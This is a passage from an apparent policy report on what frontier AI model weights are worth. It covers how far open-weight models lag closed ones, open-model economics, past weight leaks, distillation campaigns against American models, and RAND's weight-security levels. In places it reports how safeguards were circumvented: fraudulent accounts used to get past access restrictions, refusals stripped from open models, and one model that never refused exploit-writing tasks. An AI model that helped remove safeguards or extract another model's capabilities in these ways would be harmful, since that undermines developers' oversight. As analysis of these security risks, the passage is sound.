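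As of October 2026, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Banerjee's fivefold model is still hypothetical, but a company could have such a model for months before outsiders knew.

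The gain from stealing a model also depends on what the thief could use otherwise. A laboratory that can buy access to the best released models already gets most of their help with research, so stealing an unreleased model adds only its advantage over those. A laboratory that has to rely on free models would gain more, and would gain most if it also had the chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. A large state or a rival developer fits that description much better than a criminal group does.

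## What the market for open-weight models shows

Many people can download a model for free instead of stealing one. The market for open-weight models is also a natural test of what weights are worth without their owner's other assets. Everyone can have the same weights, so if one company earns more from them than another, the difference must come from something else, such as its chips, service or reputation. The test has a serious flaw, because the best models are nearly always closed. Customers who pay for a closed model may be paying for a better model rather than for the owner's other assets, so interpreting the test requires knowing how much better closed models are.

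### How far behind open models are

Testers usually express the gap between open and closed models as a lag. They score an open model, find the first closed model that scored as high, and count the time between the two releases. The length of the lag depends heavily on which tests they use.

Epoch AI, an American research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best fit

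expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, up from three in Epoch AI's October 2025 study. The average gap was 8 points on the published scale, about the same as the gap between GPT-5, which scores 150, and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are much less certain. Epoch puts the open model Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, but the confidence interval runs from 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

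The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the U.S. government, uses a similar method. Some of its tests are private, and it runs open-weight models on its own servers. In April 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch found. CAISI's figure may be higher partly because developers can't train a model on questions they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

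*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest estimate. On 3 December 2026, it put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. For hacking skills alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in October.

| Estimate by | Open model | Tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
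| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka | Ergo | General | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the open-weight model that has come closest to matching the best closed models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55 when Moonshot began selling access on 23 October. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon scored 53. Moonshot promised the weights by 4 November. A month after that date, newer closed models had come out and Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). The public therefore had weights that could match most of the leading products for a few weeks at most.

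Chinese models' lag could also grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026).

### Differences between tasks

A single figure for the lag hides large differences between tasks. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture:

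| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| Fixing public software (SWE-bench Verified) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| Rewriting a program in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| Turning a known flaw into an attack (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

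GLM-5.2 was about as good as the American models at mathematics and science, but most of those scores are so close to 100 that they could hardly differ. It did worst on PortBench, the only private test in the table, and on ExploitBench. The security firms' findings are consistent with the ExploitBench result, because a model can be good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber tasks it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

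UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that open models fall further behind on longer attacks. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over in 32 steps, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

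A weaker open model can still be a good bargain if it is cheap and the customer can spot its failures. In an invented example, an open model passes 65 per cent of a company's coding tasks and a closed one passes 85 per cent, but an attempt with the open model costs only a tenth as much. The company tries the open model first and gives only the failures to the closed one. If an attempt with the closed model costs 1 unit, the average task costs

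0.1 + 0.35 × 1 = 0.45 units,

less than half the price of using the closed model throughout, and the company solves at least as many tasks as the closed model would alone. A company that can't tell good code from bad gets no such saving, and may prefer to pay for the better model.

### Price, performance and use

Customers do not choose models on price and benchmark scores alone. In 2025 the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied usage on the routing service OpenRouter. MIT Sloan reports that open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance at release, could quickly close the remaining gap, and cost 87 per cent less to run. Yet closed models processed nearly 80 per cent of the tokens.

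Nagle and Yue estimated that average prices would have fallen by more than 70 per cent if users had switched from closed models to open ones that were both better and cheaper. Extrapolating to the whole market, they put the potential saving for 2025 at about $25 billion.

Closed models' share of the money was larger still. If s is their share of tokens and r is the price of open models as a fraction of the closed price, then

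closed share of spending = s ÷ (s + (1 − s)r).

With s at 0.8 and r at 0.13, closed models took about 97 per cent of spending.

Usage on OpenRouter has since shifted towards open models, which produced 69.1 per cent of the tokens in a later snapshot from the investor Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. At the old price ratio, closed models would still account for 77 per cent of the spending. But the price gap has narrowed for the best open models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5, and if that ratio applied to every open model, the closed share of spending would be about 47 per cent.

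OpenRouter is a poor sample of the market. Its users are mostly developers who like to compare models, while many large customers buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. It also misses everyone who runs open weights on their own machines. Its data could therefore overstate or understate the share of usage that goes to open-weight models.

Hugging Face's *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026* (2026) analyses activity on the main website for sharing open models. According to a summary in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), 1.5 per cent of the collections of files on the site accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. Models with under a billion parameters made up 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and no model from 2026 was in the top 25. Chinese developers released the largest open model in nearly every month, and Alibaba's Qwen was the most common starting point for modified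 versions.

Most downloads of open-weight models are of small ones that do simple jobs such as sorting or searching text, not of rivals to GPT-6. All-time counts also favour older models. Downloads are a bad measure of use, since a hosting company can download a model once and serve it to a million people, while an automated test may download the same small model every hour.

Both kinds of data show the rise of Chinese models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since widened their lead. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen by March 2026.

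### Why customers paid more

Nagle and Yue suggested three reasons why people kept using closed models that looked like a bad deal: switching costs, brand loyalty, and not knowing about the alternatives. OpenRouter users can change models by changing a name in the request, yet closed models had nearly 80 per cent of the tokens there, which counts against the simplest version of the first reason. Switching can still be hard for a company that has spent months fitting its prompts and harness to one model.

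Brand loyalty probably isn't the main reason either, at least among these users. Open models' share of tokens more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, even though OpenAI and Anthropic didn't become less famous.

Quality explains the change better. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that caused a sensation in January 2025, but they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its business. Public benchmarks may have made the older open models look like better substitutes for closed ones than they were. *What comes next with open models*, from the newsletter Interconnects, argues that many of the most impressive recent gains in closed models don't appear on public benchmarks. If so, some of the $25 billion that users seemed to waste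 in 2025 bought them a better product.

Trust is a reason both to choose open-weight models and to avoid them. A company that runs open weights itself can keep its data in-house, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. But many of the best open models are Chinese, which worries some customers and most American politicians. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China followed a seven-month investigation that included Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. It found that American companies widely use Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models. Much of this use is hard to trace, since a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product. Distrust has evidently not deterred these companies, though it may matter more to banks and government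 agencies.

Support is the explanation most closely tied to infrastructure. An organisation that runs GLM-5.2 itself has to provide its own access controls, logging, monitoring and security testing, according to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*. It can pay a host to do part of this, but hosts vary in how well they run the same weights. A large firm may sensibly pay several times the price per token to avoid this work, since tokens are only part of a project's cost.

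The usage data can't cleanly separate these explanations. Doing so would require comparing a closed and an open service with equally good models, and such pairs have existed only briefly.

### Who earns from a free model

Developers that give away their weights earn little compared with those that don't. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and had doubled every year since 2022. In August 2026 Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue, its recent income scaled up to a full year, at more than $65 billion. Even if Z.ai's revenue doubled again in 2026, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large. Z.ai's best model was only about six months behind at the time. A small lead in capability therefore seems to be worth a great deal of money, though Anthropic's larger sales operation and better access to American customers also explain part of the difference.

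Investors have high hopes for Z.ai relative to its sales. In July 2026 its market value was $65 billion, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue.

Much of the rest of the value goes to companies that use open weights or sell what is needed to run them. Hosts charge for each token but must compete on price with everyone else offering the same model. Cloud companies can use a free model to sell computing, as Alibaba does with Qwen, and this is presumably part of Amazon's reason for releasing Ergo. Companies that build products can also do well. Anysphere's annualised revenue passed $1 billion in November 2025, although most of that came while it relied heavily on closed models, before it based its own on Kimi. Nvidia gains from both open and closed models. Its data-centre business took in $115 billion in the year to January 2025, but it does not divide that figure between the two.

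Interconnects expects the total value around open models to exceed that of the closed laboratories in the long run, but with that value spread over so many companies that none becomes another OpenAI. Revenue figures so far favor the closed laboratories.

### Why developers publish weights, and why Meta stopped

Z.ai and Moonshot keep their models exclusive for a brief period before releasing the weights. Moonshot put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the weights for 27 July, and it planned a gap of 12 days for K3.1 Pro. Such a gap is too short for a developer to recover the cost of training. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) used Hugging Face data to estimate the costs and benefits of openness for developers. They found that the short-term benefits covered less than half of the cost at the time, so developers must be counting on later gains, such as having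 many companies build on their models.

Chinese developers may have begun to see the later gains. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that they have sustained heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committee wants to restrict Chinese models, so it has reason to stress this, but a developer that first seeks users and later raises the price would be following ordinary business logic, similar to the strategies in Xu and colleagues' economic model.

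Meta went further with Muse Spark, which it released on 8 April 2026 without weights. In July 2024 its head, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended open weights partly by arguing that Meta, unlike OpenAI, did not make its money by selling access to models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published because of safety risks. Commercial motives probably mattered too. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, well above the open models of that month, so publishing its weights would have given rivals something they could not already download. That had seldom been true of Llama. Meta has since published the weights of Muse Spark Open, so it now seems to decide model by model.

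Supporters of open weights made their case in an open letter in July 2026. In the debate that month, Artzi argued in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that exploring new methods is expensive and that, if Chinese developers did train on the outputs of American models, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Artzi also thinks outsiders can't fully estimate how much the Chinese state supports these developers. Open weights still have practical advantages for users, but both points give reason to doubt that the supply would continue at this quality if the closed developers stopped spending.

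### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Leaks resemble theft more closely than open releases do, because a developer that publishes its weights has planned for the consequences. Outsiders built on Meta's LLaMA within days of its leak in March 2023. The programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training one version to follow instructions, and called the result Alpaca. A group from several universities spent about $300 on a similar model, Vicuna. Meta was already giving the weights to approved academics, so the leak doesn't account for all of this work.

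In an internal memo that became public in May 2023, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", because volunteers were improving open models so quickly. Three years later, the closed laboratories' revenue suggests that the engineer was right about the speed of copying but wrong about its effect on profits.

Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA but lost no sales, because it wasn't selling the model. Its revenue, nearly all from advertising, rose 16 per cent in 2023 to $135 billion. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for commercial use.

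The French company Mistral sold access to models. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a file called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Testers noticed that it wrote like Mistral's models and came close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's head, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model that Mistral had built on Llama 2. Outsiders converted it back to a standard format so they could train it further, and they spliced copies together to make larger models.

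The miqu leak did not visibly hurt Mistral. A month later the company launched a better model, Mistral Large, and a partnership with Microsoft. In June 2024 it raised €600 million at a valuation of about €5.8 billion, roughly three times its value in December 2023. It might have grown faster without the leak. Companies also had good reason to avoid miqu, since nobody had a licence to use it.

Neither company lost its best current product. LLaMA was a research model, and Mistral already had a successor on the way. The leaks are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone published the weights of a model that was earning its owner billions, especially if large cloud companies felt free to host it.

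### Use by attackers

Market share also doesn't measure harm, because one criminal group can do a lot of damage without its token use appearing in any statistics.

Price matters to attackers as it does to other users. UK AISI calculated that, at the developers' list prices, a long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusals were hardly an obstacle, as GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards.

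Open models still lacked some of the most dangerous skills in the summer of 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target, while the best American models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for those models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and an attacker can also make repeated attempts.

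Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks in August to test and strengthen the safeguards, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published them under a licence with almost no conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October Epoch AI showed that the model could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

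Real attackers already use open models. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. UK AISI had found DeepSeek V4 Pro weaker at such attacks than GLM-5.2 and closed models from the previous autumn. If the reports are right, a model well behind the frontier was capable enough to break into major banks when run in a harness built for hacking.

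## Incident reports on copying through a model's outputs

Some open-weight models may owe part of their ability to the closed models they compete with. A developer can buy access to a closed model, save its answers and train its own model on them without obtaining the other company's weights. In 2026 three American companies and the U.S. government accused Chinese developers of doing this on a huge scale. The evidence that it happened is fairly strong, but nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their models gained.

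### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) traces the technique to a 2015 paper by Google researchers, who had image and speech recognition in mind. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models.

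In the 2015 version, the student learns from all the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible answers. It minimises

L = −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ,

where qᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and pᵢ is the student's. These probabilities carry more information than the answer alone. If the teacher gives a photograph a 70 per cent chance of showing a dog and a 25 per cent chance of showing a wolf, the student also learns that dogs look like wolves.

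Companies that sell access to language models generally return only text. The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts and throws out the bad answers. It then trains the student to predict each token of the rest, using the same −log p loss as in pre-training. The student has its own weights and can have a different architecture, so the copier doesn't need to know how the teacher works inside.

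*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers use a stronger model to train a weaker one. Besides supplying answers, the stronger model invents practice tasks, writes out its reasoning, cleans training data and grades the weaker model's work. Grading is most valuable when ordinary software can't check the result, as when a model converts a whole program to another programming language and has to keep every feature working.

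A model's owner can keep its weights secret but has to give customers its outputs, which are what they pay for. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* points out that American developers spend billions on computing power and hope to recover the money through subscriptions and paid access. If a copier trains a model on those outputs and gives it away, the owner has in effect helped to train a free competitor.

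### What the companies and agencies reported

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models for distillation. OpenAI also said that accounts associated with those employees had got around its access restrictions, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. The same day, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own warning in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google counted more than 100,000 prompts meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and that its systems countered them automatically. Google didn't say which companies were responsible.

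Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the three companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. They mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, programming and using tools.

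The figures in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger and cover seven Chinese developers.

| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
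| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | – | No figure; bought transcripts from resellers |

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Xiaomi took its users' conversations with its own model and reran them through Claude. These companies got realistic prompts from their users' data, while a copier without customers would have to invent or buy them.

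If Moonshot did pass requests to Claude, some customers' good opinion of Kimi was based on Claude's answers. This can't explain Kimi K3's test results, though, because other companies that ran the published weights got nearly the same scores as Moonshot's own service.

The U.S. government went furthest. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. They call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, not a supplement to it.

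### The replies and the public evidence

DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo. None of the three companies named in Anthropic's February announcement had responded publicly when TechInformed covered it.

The White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow (2026), *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded in July that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record (Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). The Chinese government insisted that the country's AI industry had progressed independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Some outside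 researchers complained that the White House had offered no evidence, and pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

Xia's dates are wrong. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, which gave Moonshot about five weeks. That is still very little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, but it's enough to add Fable's answers late in post-training. Copiers can move quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Xia's reply is a good argument against the claim that K3 is simply a copy of Fable, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable's outputs.

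Outsiders can't check most of the accusations. Anthropic has published totals, dates and descriptions of what the companies asked for, but not the logs. It also competes with the companies it accuses, and it uses the disclosures to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. The security agencies state their findings without the underlying data, and some details look wrong. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 and V3 months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. Later updates to R1 or V3 might explain part of this, but the agencies date the activity to between late 2024 and mid-2025, which is still too early for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

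Still, three rival American companies described similar behaviour, and Anthropic says partners saw the same actors on their own platforms. Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks the evidence of distillation is strong. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaigns took place but to be sceptical of claims about exactly which model contributed to which.

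### How much ability the student gains

Early experiments suggested that distillation was overrated. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's outputs. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of the models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving unless the training data covered the task closely. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without much of its ability. Starting from a better base model helped far more than training on more of ChatGPT's answers.

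Results changed once developers trained student models on long, step-by-step reasoning. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek reported using the model to produce about 800,000 training examples and training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. At this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning, which leaves a model to find its own solutions. The student model scored 72.6 per cent on an American school mathematics competition, compared with 47 per cent for the same base model trained by reinforcement learning.

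The number of examples can be small. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent. A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must already have been in Qwen's weights. The examples taught it to use that knowledge by reasoning at length. This also helps explain the poor results in 2023, when the student models were smaller and weaker and ChatGPT's short answers contained little reasoning to copy.

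Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 describes a further improvement, in which the student attempts the problem first and the teacher then grades the attempt. This raised a small model's score from 55 per cent with ordinary distillation to 74.4 per cent, using about a tenth of the computation that reinforcement learning required. The student benefits because it gets corrections to its own mistakes. Alibaba had the teacher's weights, so it could compare the two models' probabilities for every token. A copier that receives only text gets a cruder signal, although Microsoft researchers have shown that a similar method can still work.

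Competition mathematics suits distillation unusually well because the copier can check the final answers and discard the wrong ones. There is less public evidence on the long programming tasks that the Chinese companies allegedly targeted. Anthropic says its own experiments produced "significant uplift" in programming, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no scores. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even if the training examples contained little about them. The teacher's safeguards, however, do not carry over. OpenAI also made this point in its memo, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

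### What the copiers supplied themselves

The amount of text is a poor guide to what the Chinese companies gained. CNAS cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It writes that each company's share would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens of example answers that DeepSeek is thought to have used in training R1. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times that amount. But DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of the exchanges, so on Lambert's estimate it got between 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. MiniMax, which made most of the exchanges, got far more.

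Even 400 billion tokens is only 4 per cent of Ord's rough figure of 10 trillion for pre-training. The copiers had to find the rest of the data and pay for the computing themselves. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the base model for R1, according to NDTV's *OpenAI says Chinese rival DeepSeek distilled US AI models*. That equals 2,000 chips running for about two months. Nvidia's engineers also gave DeepSeek technical help with R1. Distillation could not have supplied the chips, and a model's outputs don't reveal its architecture.

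Distillation does save some computing power, because the teacher model runs on the American company's chips and the copier can keep more of its own for training. Distillation may also save on staff and contractors to write examples and build practice tasks. CNAS suspects that Chinese developers rely on American models partly because China has fewer companies that sell these. Once one developer has published a distilled model, others can learn from it at little cost.

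Outsiders can't measure the total gain from distillation. As CNAS explains, a proper experiment would train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and each training run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores don't isolate the effect of distillation either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because distillation transfers those skills more easily, or perhaps because their developers worked harder on skills that customers pay for.

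CNAS argues that so many capable companies would hardly have gone to this trouble if distillation didn't help. That is a good reason to think it does, but the security agencies go too far when they infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Toner's view fits the experiments better. She thinks distillation lets Chinese developers speed up or skip parts of training, but is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow American companies so closely. If she is right, open models would fall further behind without distillation but would still progress.

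### What the owner can see

Anthropic discovered these campaigns through its telemetry. Tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts look suspicious, even if each one, such as a request for help with data analysis, looks harmless on its own. Anthropic then used account records and technical details to help work out who was behind the campaigns, and it says it traced accounts in DeepSeek's campaign to individual researchers. It noticed MiniMax's campaign early enough to watch the company collect data for a model that was not yet on sale.

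Owners can use what they see to ban accounts, hide more of a model's reasoning or block certain requests. Anthropic reports that Z.ai gave up trying to distil Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to older or less protected models. Toner warns that stricter controls also catch legitimate customers, so an owner has to give up some sales to keep copiers out. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public, but it also forgoes the revenue from a public release.

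Detection has large gaps. Many customers use Claude or GPT through a cloud company, and Amazon, for example, promises not to share their inputs and outputs with the model's developer. A copier that spreads its requests over several services shows each only a small part of the campaign. SenseTime allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations, which may have looked like ordinary use at the time. The published totals therefore probably understate distillation.

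In April 2026, Kratsios suggested that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A distilled model keeps its abilities after its developer loses access to the original model, but the developer may struggle to keep up with the next generation.

Someone who has stolen the weights can avoid all of this. They run the model on their own chips, so the owner receives no requests to count and has no account to ban. They can read the model's full reasoning and all its probabilities, and they can train the model directly instead of building a student. They can also generate training data for a student quickly. At the rate of about 1,070 tokens a second per chip that DeepSeek reported for its own service, 1,000 chips would need two to four days to generate as much text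 as Lambert attributes to all 16 million exchanges.

Someone who steals a model's weights can also hide how they use it from the owner. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their customers' requests on to Anthropic, and in doing so sent it surveillance footage from a user probably linked to the Chinese army and working passwords for a Russian government database. An army that ran stolen weights in its own data centre would send the owner no such data, so the owner's best chance of catching it would be to notice the theft itself.

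## What follows for weight security, compute controls and access rules

A developer can't monitor its model once someone else runs the weights, so it has a strong reason to prevent theft. RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first is that a thief gets the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research, which for Google's Gemini Ultra included nearly $200 million in training costs. The second is that weights are easier to guard than secrets an engineer can memorise, because a terabyte of data has to leave over a network or on a disk. Many employees use the model but few need to read the whole file, so a company can limit the rest to software that returns only the model's outputs.

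### What the owner loses with the file

Much of a model's safety can lie outside its weights, as two of Anthropic's products show. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, points out that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable is on general sale and has broader filters that block dangerous requests, while Mythos is available only by invitation. Anyone who stole Fable's weights would therefore also have the restricted model.

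An owner that keeps control of its weights can cut off access after a mistake. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for about two weeks the contractors could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, closing that route would not have stopped them from using the model.

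Trained refusals are copied along with a model's weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove them. A more durable safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. One team filtered out biological material using less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. Another attempt, on gpt-oss, didn't work. Filtering is also poorly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

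### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and military seizure. It divided attackers into five groups by their resources and defined each security level by the group it should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
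| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted software for reaching the weights, approval by several people for sensitive access |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers |

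Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the weights even while a chip is running the model. RAND's experts strongly agreed that it was a promising next step, though it was not ready for everyday use in 2024.

SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If an attacker had a one in ten chance of getting through each layer, two layers would let through one attempt in 100 and eight would let through one in 100 million. Real layers are never fully independent, since one bribed administrator might get a thief past several of them.

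Limits on outgoing data slow theft because the weights file is so large. The sixteen-chip system in the earlier example served 280 agents at 50 tokens a second. At about four bytes per token, its legitimate output is 56 kilobytes a second. If the hardware capped output at that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 200 days, even if the thief used all the bandwidth and left none for customers. But a thief who controlled 1,000 such systems could split the file among them and finish in about five hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

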